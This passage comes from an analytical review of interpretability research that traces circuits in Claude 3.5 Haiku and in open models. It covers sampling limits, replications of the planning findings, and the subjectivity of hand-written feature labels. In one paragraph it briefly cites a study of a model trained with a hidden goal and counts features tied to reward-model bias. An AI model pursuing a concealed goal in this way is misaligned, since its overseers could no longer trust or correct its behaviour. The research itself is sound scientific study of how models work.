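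For the Haiku paper, Lindsey and colleagues changed the procedure in two ways that affect what a reader sees. They tagged nodes they found particularly interesting in the original graph so that pruning would keep them. These are real nodes with computed edges, so tagging them doesn't add a false mechanism, but a reader can no longer assume that every node in a published graph was kept because of its influence score. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one for each token position. This simplifies the graph, but a reader who counts error nodes will underestimate how many layers have unexplained activity.

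The drawn diagram is smaller still because it omits the "boring" features, which the researchers say make up a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt. Ameisen and colleagues have a reasonable argument for not measuring how much the drawn part explains by itself. If someone removed the features that merely mark an addition problem as arithmetic, the model might stop producing numbers at all, even if the diagram correctly showed how it chooses between 95 and 96. A low score would therefore be weak evidence that the diagram was wrong.

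They suggest that a better measure might come from families of similar prompts. Researchers could set aside the features that are active on every prompt in a family and study the ones that vary. With the state-capital prompts, this would separate the Texas features from the California ones. It might also discard the "capital" features, which are active on both prompts but essential to the explanation, so the rule would need some refinement. Until such a measure exists, nobody can quantify what the diagrams leave out.

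### What one quarter says about frequency

None of this undermines an existence proof, which needs one good example. It matters a great deal for claims about how often something happens.

Suppose researchers try 100 prompts of some kind, can read the graphs for 25 of them, and find the same mechanism in all 25. Based on those 25 graphs alone, the mechanism's true frequency across the 100 prompts could be anywhere from 25 percent, if it is absent from the other 75, to 100 percent, if it is present in all of them.

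More generally, let L be the share of prompts with readable graphs, m the share of those that show the mechanism, and u the share of the unreadable ones in which the model also uses it. The true frequency is

F = L · m + (1 − L) · u

Nobody knows u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With L at 0.25, this leaves a range 75 percentage points wide for any mechanism's true frequency. A mechanism that appears in half of the readable graphs has a true frequency between 12.5 and 87.5 percent, and one that never appears in them could still operate on up to 75 percent of prompts.

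Reading more graphs doesn't narrow the range of possible frequencies if the same share remain unreadable. The range is just as wide with 1,000 prompts and 250 readable graphs. Ordinary sampling error is a much smaller problem. If 25 randomly chosen readable graphs all show a mechanism, a standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that it is missing from at most about 11 percent of readable cases. A method that made more graphs readable would help much more. If researchers could read 90 graphs out of 100 and found the mechanism in every one, its frequency would have to be at least 90 percent.

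The calculation covers only the prompts that researchers tried, and the one-quarter figure mixes many kinds of prompt. The method may succeed much more often than average on short factual questions, which would narrow the range for two-step recall, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report separate success rates for each behaviour. They report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they can't tell whether the model wasn't planning or the transcoder lacked the right features, which is the uncertainty that u represents.

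### Which claims are about frequency

In the paper's list of limitations, Lindsey and colleagues write that their results are "only claims about specific examples". Most of the case studies keep their claims this narrow. The Dallas study, for instance, offers evidence of two-step reasoning "in this example".

The introduction claims that Haiku "routinely" reasons in several steps, but the case studies don't give a rate that would justify the word. The state-capital study, which provides the most direct evidence, examines a handful of prompts with nearly identical wording. In discussing related work, Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier research in which two-step recall was not always present and didn't explain all the relevant behaviour, and they describe this as consistent with their own results. This doesn't contradict the introduction, since "routinely" doesn't have to mean "always".

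Lindsey and colleagues also generalize from a few graphs in their study of familiar names. Based on the graph for the Michael Batkin question, they suggest that the "can't answer" features are active by default for any prompt in dialogue format. Their reason is that these features receive direct input from others that are active across dialogues in general. Researchers could test this claim fairly easily by recording the activity of the same features on several hundred questions about real and invented people.

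They ran a check of this kind on the model with a hidden goal. Besides the reward-model bias feature that was active in all 100 dialogues, they counted five related ones:

| Related feature | Active in dialogues | Active in the same texts without dialogue format |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 19% | 1% |
| C | 68% | 0% |
| D | 92% | 0% |
| E | 100% | 3% |

This test is much better evidence of frequency than a collection of graphs. A dialogue didn't need a readable graph to be counted, so no cases dropped out. The counts also showed differences that a few hand-picked examples could easily have missed, such as the feature that was active in only 19 percent of dialogues. However, the dialogues were all short and had the same format, and activity alone doesn't show that a feature influenced the answer. To show influence, the researchers relied on three separate case studies with interventions.

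Addition allowed an even more complete check. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they didn't need to rely on a sample, and plotted when each feature was active. One feature active on 36 + 59 also responded to every other sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It also connects to features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on. The researchers still labelled the features by hand, and the plots don't prove that the model uses the same route for every sum. But the plots support a much broader claim than the graph of one sum could.

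Most subjects are harder to enumerate than two-digit addition, and it can be hard to decide when two prompts use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Counting how often one "say 'during'" feature is active would therefore underestimate how often the model does something similar. Counting a group of features would help, but researchers would first have to decide which features belong in it.

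### Whether disclosure is enough

Lindsey and colleagues can reply that they disclosed the selection. They call their cases a biased sample in the introduction, list the conditions under which the method fails, and together with Ameisen and colleagues publish graphs of several failures. They also include a medical example that is only partly clear. A man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. This is a good question for distinguishing heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The graph links the symptoms to heart failure but only weakly to the coronary condition, and Lindsey and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model was comparing the two.

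This disclosure is a good answer to any charge that Anthropic hid bad results, and it leaves intact the claims that particular mechanisms exist. But readers can't correct for the bias in the sample without knowing how many prompts failed, of what kinds and why. Anthropic's announcement also made the work sound broader by describing the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". This probably meant that each task illustrates a type of behaviour, such as planning or refusing, but many readers will take it to mean that the results are typical, which the paper denies.

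*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) has a defined sample, which the Claude 3.5 Haiku paper lacks. It uses a different attribution method to examine 57 mistakes that language models made on standard benchmarks, with 21 from a test of following instructions, 19 from a coding test and 17 from a mathematics test. Of these, 23 fell into the category that received a detailed graph analysis, so anything found in all 23 graphs applies to at least 40 percent of the 57 failures. The sample also made a negative result possible. Some patterns held across the failures, such as the location of the most important layers, but the graphs didn't sort into clearly separate types on any single structural measure, although a few selected graphs could have given the impression that they did.

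A comparable study of Haiku could measure how often the graphs are readable by drawing 200 prompts at random from a large collection of real requests. Before starting, the researchers would set the rule for choosing the target token, the pruning level and the time allowed for reading. They would report every result, including failures and their causes. If a quarter of the graphs were readable, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

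The list of causes of failure might be more useful than the success rate. If most failures came from attention, larger transcoders would do little to fix them, and researchers would do better to work on tracing why the model attends where it does. If error nodes were the main cause, more features might help. Breaking down the results by type of request would also show whether the method works on the prompts that matter most for safety, such as disguised requests for malware.

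A random sample would still leave u unknown for the prompts with unreadable graphs. To learn about those, researchers would need tests that don't depend on reading a graph. For example, they could take the Texas features from the Dallas prompt, run the California swap on hundreds of questions about Texas cities, and count how often the answer changes as predicted.

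## Whether the findings recur in other prompts and other models

A circuit traced on one prompt is more credible if its parts also appear on other prompts or in other models. Lindsey and colleagues checked for this within Haiku in a few of their case studies. Other groups have since looked for the same mechanisms in open-weight models.

### Other prompts inside Haiku

To study concepts shared across languages, the researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three simplified diagrams look much alike. Features for smallness and for antonyms together promote the idea of largeness, and a separate group of features tracks the language so that the answer is in the right one.

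The features behind the diagrams match less well across the three prompts than the diagrams do. Of the 27 features that the researchers placed in multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. As a count of the features that all three prompts use, 20 may be too high, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer, and 10 may be too low, because pruning removes features that fall just short of the cut-off. Lindsey and colleagues call the circuits "very similar", which fits the diagrams better than the lists of features.

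An intervention gives more direct evidence that the languages share a mechanism. The researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages, although the injected features had to be about four times as active as on the English prompt.

For a broader test, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics, with translations into French and Chinese, and measured how far the active features overlapped:

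overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version

If each language version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or one third. Features in the middle layers overlapped much more than those at the beginning and end. Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Like the count of features over 100 dialogues, this result doesn't depend on readable graphs. It shows that Haiku represents the same concepts across languages, but not that it uses them in the same circuits.

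The addition study has the best example of a feature recurring where nobody had planned to look. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers read through ordinary texts that activate it and found tables of astronomical measurements, a table of business costs, and academic citations, few of which contain a written sum.

In one citation, Haiku has to supply the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The graph for this citation contained five features that the researchers recognised from simple sums. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels imply. This citation comes from the list of examples for the "6 plus 9" feature, so it can't show how much of Haiku's arithmetic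 works this way, but it does show that the feature's role extends well beyond the prompt on which the researchers found it.

### The rhyming poem

The planning study has attracted the most follow-up work. In it, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" begins with features on "it", the last word of the first line. These activate features for rhymes with "it" and similar sounds, which activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. The "rabbit" features later feed into features that promote the word.

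In the separate graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features for comparisons. This suggests the planned word affects the wording that leads up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit". They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" at different tokens while adding a feature for "green" from another poem, and the final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

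Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and report that Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The 70 percent is the success rate of plans that the researchers inserted, so we can infer little from it about how often Haiku makes a plan of its own.

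The paper prints four of these poems as examples of success, but one of them doesn't end with the injected word. Its first line is about clouds and rain, and with "rabbit" injected, Haiku's second line is "Soft and slow like a timid hare." Either the count included near-synonyms or the example shouldn't be in the table. The effect on the total is probably small. If the 70 percent covers both words in all 25 poems, that is 35 of 50 cases, and removing one would lower it to 68 percent. The example matters more as evidence of what the feature represents. Here the feature seems to have carried the idea of a rabbit-like animal, whereas a plan for a rhyme has to specify a word or at least a sound.

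### Looking for the same plan in open models

Four later studies tested for planning in models with public weights. The researchers generally distinguish two kinds of planning, and the Haiku study claims both. In forward planning, the model represents a later word or rhyme in advance, and this representation helps produce that word or rhyme. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between.

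In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features and set two conditions for planning. First, a feature must directly promote a word that comes later. Second, weakening that feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token leading up to the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output.

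No part of the circuit met both conditions. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2-2B improvised the rhyme. This result clearly differs from Haiku's on the same prompt, but it comes from one poem and a very small model. The test also detects only plans for a specific word, so it could miss a plan for a sound.

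The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. Of 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, the researchers could classify its approach on 24. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and the other 36 remained unclassified. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item. When the model wrote a comma, a feature for the "1" that would later select that item was already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. Even within one model, planning on one task is a poor guide to whether it will plan on the next.

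A much larger comparison led to what looks like the opposite conclusion. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as "a universal mechanism". They wrote no graphs. Instead they used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity:

s = 1.5 × (average activity for the target rhyme − average activity for the original rhyme)

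They used 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, 85 to calculate the averages and 20 for testing. They added s at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second line, 50 times for each test line. In one example the first line ends in "brick", and Gemma2 9B would normally continue with a house that stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards a different rhyme, it tended to write "sun and rain" instead.

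When the researchers steered on the last word of the first line, the rhyme changed in every model. In all but the models worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. This is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds, because steering on that word may change the model's representation of the sound it has to rhyme with. That would also change the rhyme in a model that did no planning and used the first line's last word only when it needed a rhyme.

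Their test of backward planning is more informative. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the line had been leading up to "trick", the model should still tend to choose a word with that rhyme. All the models did so more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they also tended to choose a word with the new rhyme. The middle of the line therefore depends to some extent on the coming rhyme, even in small models.

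Two further results give less support to the idea that the Haiku finding holds across models. Steering at the line break, where Haiku's "rabbit" features were active, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues also steered those two models towards a single word, "light" or "night". This changed the word's probability by at most 20 percent in the smaller model and 50 percent in the larger one, less than when they steered towards a rhyme family. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

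### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break more closely in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from each model's activity. In the largest model of each family, activity at the line break already contained information about the second line's rhyme.

The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes, copied its activity at one token from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line switched rhyme. The table gives the results for four of the larger models when they replaced the activity in every layer at once.

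| Model | Switched rhyme when the last word was replaced | Switched rhyme when the line break was replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models that relied heavily on the line break. The others had rhyme information there but took the rhyme from the last word. Finding rhyme information in a model therefore doesn't establish that the model uses it to plan, so the Haiku interventions are better evidence of planning than the presence of "rabbit" features. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the line break. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions per pair, so the exact rates are uncertain. The gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is still too large to be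 sampling error.

Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B move the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Those five heads reproduced about 90 percent of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. Replacing the most relevant MLP outputs had no effect. If Haiku moves its rhyme in the same way, an attribution graph would show only that the information had arrived, because the graph holds attention fixed.

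The line break may not be the only place where Haiku stores its plan for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues point out that the original study didn't analyse activity on the last word of the first line. The Haiku graph does include features on that word, but the researchers ran their rhyme-swapping tests at the line break. In Gemma3 27B, the rhyme survived when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the last word alone or the line break alone, but failed when they blocked both, so a model can evidently keep the information in two places.

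*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is the study closest in method to the original. Emmanuel Ameisen was a core contributor to the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent check, but its results do not strongly support the idea that models in general plan their poems. The researchers traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models and tested them on 985 first lines. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers steered it towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, it produced that rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which they count as forward planning.

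They found little backward planning. Replacing the original second line with the steered model's own made almost no difference to how easily the model reached the new rhyme. It should have helped if the steered model had been writing towards that rhyme. In the circuits, features that detect the approaching end of a line cause the model to look back and retrieve the rhyme late. In a minority of couplets, there were features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night", so the model may plan short phrases.

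Qwen models did better when they had to plan only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", and its features for "accountant" were already active when it did. Smaller models often chose "a", although some had weaker versions of the same mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues over backward planning partly because their tests can detect effects of different sizes. Maar and colleagues test whether a line points to its rhyme more than it would by chance, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether a line written for a new rhyme suits that rhyme better than the old line does. A line with only slightly adjusted wording could pass the first test and fail the second, which is harder. Under either definition of backward planning, the open models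 show less of it than Claude 3.5 Haiku did in its poem, where a specific word seems to have determined the structure of the sentence.

None of these studies tested Haiku, so none contradicts the original claim. They support the idea that a model can represent a rhyme early and use it later, but they also limit what we can infer from Haiku about other models. Other researchers have found use of the line break in only a few open models, and they have had the most trouble finding planning for a single word like "rabbit".

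### The same tools on other models

Several groups have rebuilt the graph-drawing method and reproduced many of the original findings, according to the joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. When the reviewers asked Gemma-2-2B to complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Texas features became active first, followed by "say Austin" features. As in Haiku, there were also shortcut paths from Dallas straight to Austin. Gemma-2-2B is far smaller than a production model and was trained by a different company, so this is good evidence that the two-step route through Texas isn't peculiar to Haiku.

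The method has also produced results that the Haiku study didn't contain. Llama-3.2-1B has features that mark clause boundaries, and it uses them on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, as in the continuation "he was arrested", or it may be the subject of a new clause, as in "was discarded". When researchers intervened on these features, the model's continuation changed.

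Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms found in small models are often "less 'exciting'" than those in Haiku, perhaps because small models do fewer interesting things. Researchers can therefore replicate the findings on simple factual recall in an open model much more easily than those on, say, the pursuit of a hidden goal.

Some of what recurs across models may come from using the same kind of tool on each. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the full rhyme. The review leaves open whether the models really combine separate features this way or whether the transcoder has split one rhyme into pieces. Addition raises a similar doubt. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show a collection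 of lookup tables. Training encourages a transcoder to preserve information, but not necessarily this kind of geometry.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the tool on a task that researchers had already explained by other means. It looks at how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer has to be greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, and the cutoff moves with the starting year.

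The cross-layer transcoder also found features that promote later years, without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But many of them don't compare the two years in any general way:

- The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It would favour 62 even if the war began in 1790.
- Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is 11, more like a stored special case than a comparison.
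- A feature ranked 14th of 137 by influence favours small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.
- One feature promotes even numbers after odd starting years. It is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

Goodfire's researchers describe this as somewhat less clean than the 2023 account. They chose their features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier team combined results from many, and they suggest that using more prompts might remove some of the distracting features. They also measured each feature's effect on the answer in isolation, with a technique designed for ordinary transformers. The result shows that an attribution graph can recover the broad outline of a known mechanism and still differ from the earlier account of its parts. It doesn't settle which account is closer to GPT-2's real calculation. Most of the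 Haiku circuits have no earlier explanation to compare them with.

### The capitals circuit without a transcoder

If a transcoder can add structure that isn't in the model, a finding is more reliable when it also appears without one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the Dallas question through the original MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method uses no replacement features, so it has no error nodes for missing MLP activity.

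A program picked out 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. The researchers then selected 23 of them by hand because their automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful. These 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as in the Haiku diagram. When the researchers raised or lowered the activity of each group, the model's top answer changed for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

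In a test on 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activity of one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state on most of the questions. This is a stronger test of recurrence than a second Dallas diagram, because the same neuron had a similar role across many states.

This study makes it unlikely that the two-step route is an artifact of the transcoder. It is a less independent test of the six groups, because Arora and colleagues knew the Haiku diagram when they chose their 23 neurons. The other 234 neurons, about nine tenths of the traced circuit, aren't in the simplified picture. The neurons also match less neatly than the group names suggest. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues hold attention fixed when they trace influence, as the Haiku researchers did, so the two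 methods share that limitation.

### Familiar prompts and a closed model

Recurrence in several models, with more than one method, is good evidence that the Haiku circuits were not one-off accidents, most clearly for two-step recall. It is weaker evidence against the objection that the cases were selected, because replications often started from prompts that had already worked. For example, the Dallas question was reused in Gemma and Llama, the carrot couplet in Gemma-2-2B, and the French prompt for the opposite of "small" in another Gemma graph.

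Reusing a prompt makes two models easier to compare, but a second success with Dallas can't show how the method does on questions that nobody has selected, and it doesn't narrow the range of possible frequencies for Haiku. By the time of the joint review, users of the public website Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs. That count shows how widely people can now use the method, but not how many of the graphs made sense. The sets of 50 capital questions and roughly 1,000 first lines are more useful here because the researchers had to report failures along with successes.

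Outsiders also can't rerun the original experiments. Anthropic has published interactive graphs that let readers inspect the features behind each diagram, but they can't trace Haiku's response to a new prompt or repeat an intervention at a different strength. Maar and colleagues write that the findings "cannot be independently reproduced" because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest open model.

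Anthropic could close much of this gap by running Maar and colleagues' test on Haiku, at both the last word and the line break, and comparing the results directly with those from the 23 open models. Maar and colleagues have released their first lines and code, and their steering method needs no transcoder. Repeating the "light" and "night" experiment would also show whether Haiku can plan for a particular word more reliably than the open models can, or whether "rabbit" was an unusually good example.

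## What the hand-written labels and groupings add

When Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama, they sorted their hand-picked neurons into the same six groups as in the Haiku diagram. Names such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and any mistakes in them, can therefore carry over from one study to the next. Without labels and groups, the Dallas graph would be a network of numbered features, and readers couldn't tell that one of its paths runs through Texas.

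### What goes into a label

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, the tokens it promotes and, if necessary, its neighbours in the graph. Features near the beginning and end of a model are usually the easiest to label. One Haiku feature is active on tokens ending in the digit 6, and on "six" and "June". A feature in the small research model promotes the names of sports, though to see this a researcher has to notice that "lac" is the first token of "lacrosse".

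The evidence is weaker in the middle layers. One feature is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D. Many, but not all, of the tokens it promotes also have D as their second letter. The researchers still labelled it "say '_D'" because middle-layer features also act through later features, and the list of directly promoted tokens doesn't capture those effects. Another feature is active on the first letter of various uppercase strings that don't seem to be acronyms. The passages have nothing else obvious in common, but the tokens the feature most suppresses look like parts of acronyms, so the researchers tentatively labelled it as suppressing acronyms.

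For features like these, it makes sense to look at the neighbours, but the label can then become circular. Suppose a researcher expects the model to get from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and finds a feature on that path whose passages cover Texan politics, cattle farming and a few unrelated subjects. Given its position, "Texas" is the natural label. With that label, the diagram seems to confirm that the path goes through Texas, although the researcher's expectation helped produce the label. The edges are real evidence, because a program calculated them before anyone named the feature. But if the researcher used them to choose the label, the label shouldn't count as further support for the same explanation.

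Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels before the interventions, so the results couldn't influence the labels, but the graph still could. To prevent that, one person would have to label the features using only their passages and promoted tokens, and a second person would then check whether the labels make sense together in the graph.

### What grouping adds

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections, depending on the claim they are making. The same feature can belong to different groups under different criteria, as with the feature for landmarks in central Texas that ended up in the "say Austin" group.

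Moving a feature from one box to another also changes the strength of the arrows. An arrow's strength is the average share of input that features in the second box get from the first, with more weight on features that get more of their input from outside their own box. Suppose the second box has two equally weighted features, and one gets 40 percent of its input from the Texas features while the other gets none. The arrow from Texas then has a strength of 0.2. If a researcher moves the second feature to another box, the strength doubles to 0.4, although nothing has changed in the model or the full graph.

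The researchers also allow polysemantic features into a group if one of their meanings fits the prompt. In the small research model, the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has a group called "Michael Jordan and celebrities". It includes features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other famous people, as well as one that the researchers describe as responding to "Jordan or Conditioner, especially after air". Others combine Jordan with the old west or with democracy in Chinese text. One feature in the group is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

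There is good reason to include such features, because the prompt doesn't mention synergy or air conditioning, so their connection to Jordan is probably what matters here. But a feature with several unrelated meanings can fit into several groups, and a reader who sees only a group's name won't know how loosely some of its members fit.

Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping process "inherently somewhat subjective", though the choice of members isn't completely free. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. But they didn't try to measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible.

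*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a stricter method. Its program tests each feature on a set of related prompts, then sorts the features by fixed rules into those that represent a concept, those that represent a relationship, and those that promote a particular output. Fixed rules can also produce bad groups, but they don't change to suit the conclusion a researcher wants to illustrate.

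### Checking labels against every sum

Addition is the best test of the labels because Ameisen and colleagues' plots cover all 10,000 sums, so they show everything a feature does within that domain. Each plot is a square grid with the two numbers being added on its axes, and most of the important features form one of three patterns.

| Type of feature | When it is active | Pattern on the grid |
|---|---|---|
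| Add function | One of the numbers meets a condition, such as ending in 9 | Vertical or horizontal stripes |
| Lookup table | Both numbers meet a condition, such as one ending in 6 and the other in 9 | Separate points, often repeated at regular intervals |
| Sum | The total meets a condition, such as ending in 5 | Diagonal stripes |

When the researchers labelled these features from ordinary text alone, they made "numerous mistakes". In one case, they labelled a lookup-table feature for "6 plus 9" as a sum feature for totals ending in 5. In the passages that activated the feature, the next number ended in 5, which fits both labels. The labels differ on sums such as 12 + 13, where the total ends in 5 but the feature is inactive, so a researcher who looks only at passages that activate the feature will never see such a case.

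The mistaken label is much too broad. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 have a total ending in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, in either order.

The mistake also changes the explanation of how the model adds. Before its threshold applies, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions. If it draws directly on the two numbers a and b, its input has the form

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + constant

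It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect a total of 5 in a single step from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide in the graph. If the researchers had kept the label "sum ends in 5", their diagram would have omitted that step and shown the model doing something that this kind of feature can't do.

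Some features respond to approximate sizes, such as numbers near 30, and the researchers also struggled to tell broad ranges from narrow ones. They found it hard to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just appeared to because those inputs were common in their collection of texts.

### Refusal and other fuzzy subjects

The researchers expected these problems to be worse where they had no such plots, and gave the example of "dozens of gradations of refusal features". Nobody can list every harmful request the way one can list every two-digit sum, and people disagree about which requests are harmful. If one feature responds to dangerous requests in general and another to requests for dangerous instructions, the passages that activate them may look almost the same.

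Ameisen and colleagues suspect their diagrams of ordinary language already have this fault. A box labeled "harmful request", "unknown entity" or "notions of largeness" may combine features that have different roles at different depths in the model. They write that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

Researchers can check a label without a complete list of inputs by writing new text that should activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did this for features from the open model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new ones with the same properties. They then measured the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it was active on the new passages.

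One example is a feature for harmful requests. If it is active on almost all harmful requests, studying it can reveal how the model handles such requests in general. If it is active on only some of them, a circuit built around it explains those cases and perhaps no others. The passages that activate the feature look like harmful requests in both cases, so reading them doesn't show how many harmful requests the feature misses.

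Most features responded to similar new text, including most of those that were easy to interpret. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 percent) on no more than a fifth. But the true share of failures could be higher, because the researchers had already excluded about four fifths of their original sample, including rare features and those that stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They acknowledge that this may have favoured simpler features.

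Badly written passages don't seem to explain the failures. In a blinded check, people compared new passages that had failed to activate a feature with the original passages that did. They rated 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of other passages that activated the feature. A person labelling these features would have had no reason to expect the failures.

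When Tian and colleagues also added an automatically written description of the feature to their instructions, the new passages activated the feature less often. After looking at samples, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

### No single feature for "during"

Haiku's transcoder has the same problem even with a single output word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts for the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would have been active on all twelve, but each candidate was active on only some.

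Given more features to work with, a transcoder tends to replace a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. If a feature for algebra is active, the transcoder can reduce its training penalty for active features by leaving the feature for mathematics inactive. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Someone who labels it "U.S. cities" after reading the passages that activate it will probably miss the two exceptions.

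A box labelled "say 'during'" is therefore a collection of the narrower features active on one prompt, and a box with the same name on another prompt can contain different features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalizes, and they think grouping by hand probably also loses information.

The name of the box also hides the open question of whether Haiku has a single way of producing "during" that the transcoder has split up, or uses different mechanisms in different contexts. The diagram looks the same in both cases. Training a larger transcoder is unlikely to solve the problem, since Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity also fell as sparse autoencoders grew.

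Splitting leaves researchers with many similar features and few short names for them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study of two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns". According to their notes, some of these were active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages.

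All 101 features may well respond to plural nouns, so their labels were not necessarily wrong. But on average, a label in this collection narrows the choice only to the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. Labels would probably be shared less often in a random sample, since nearly all the most common labels in this one concern singular and plural words. Even so, saying that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" doesn't identify any particular part of the model.

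### How well labels predict activity

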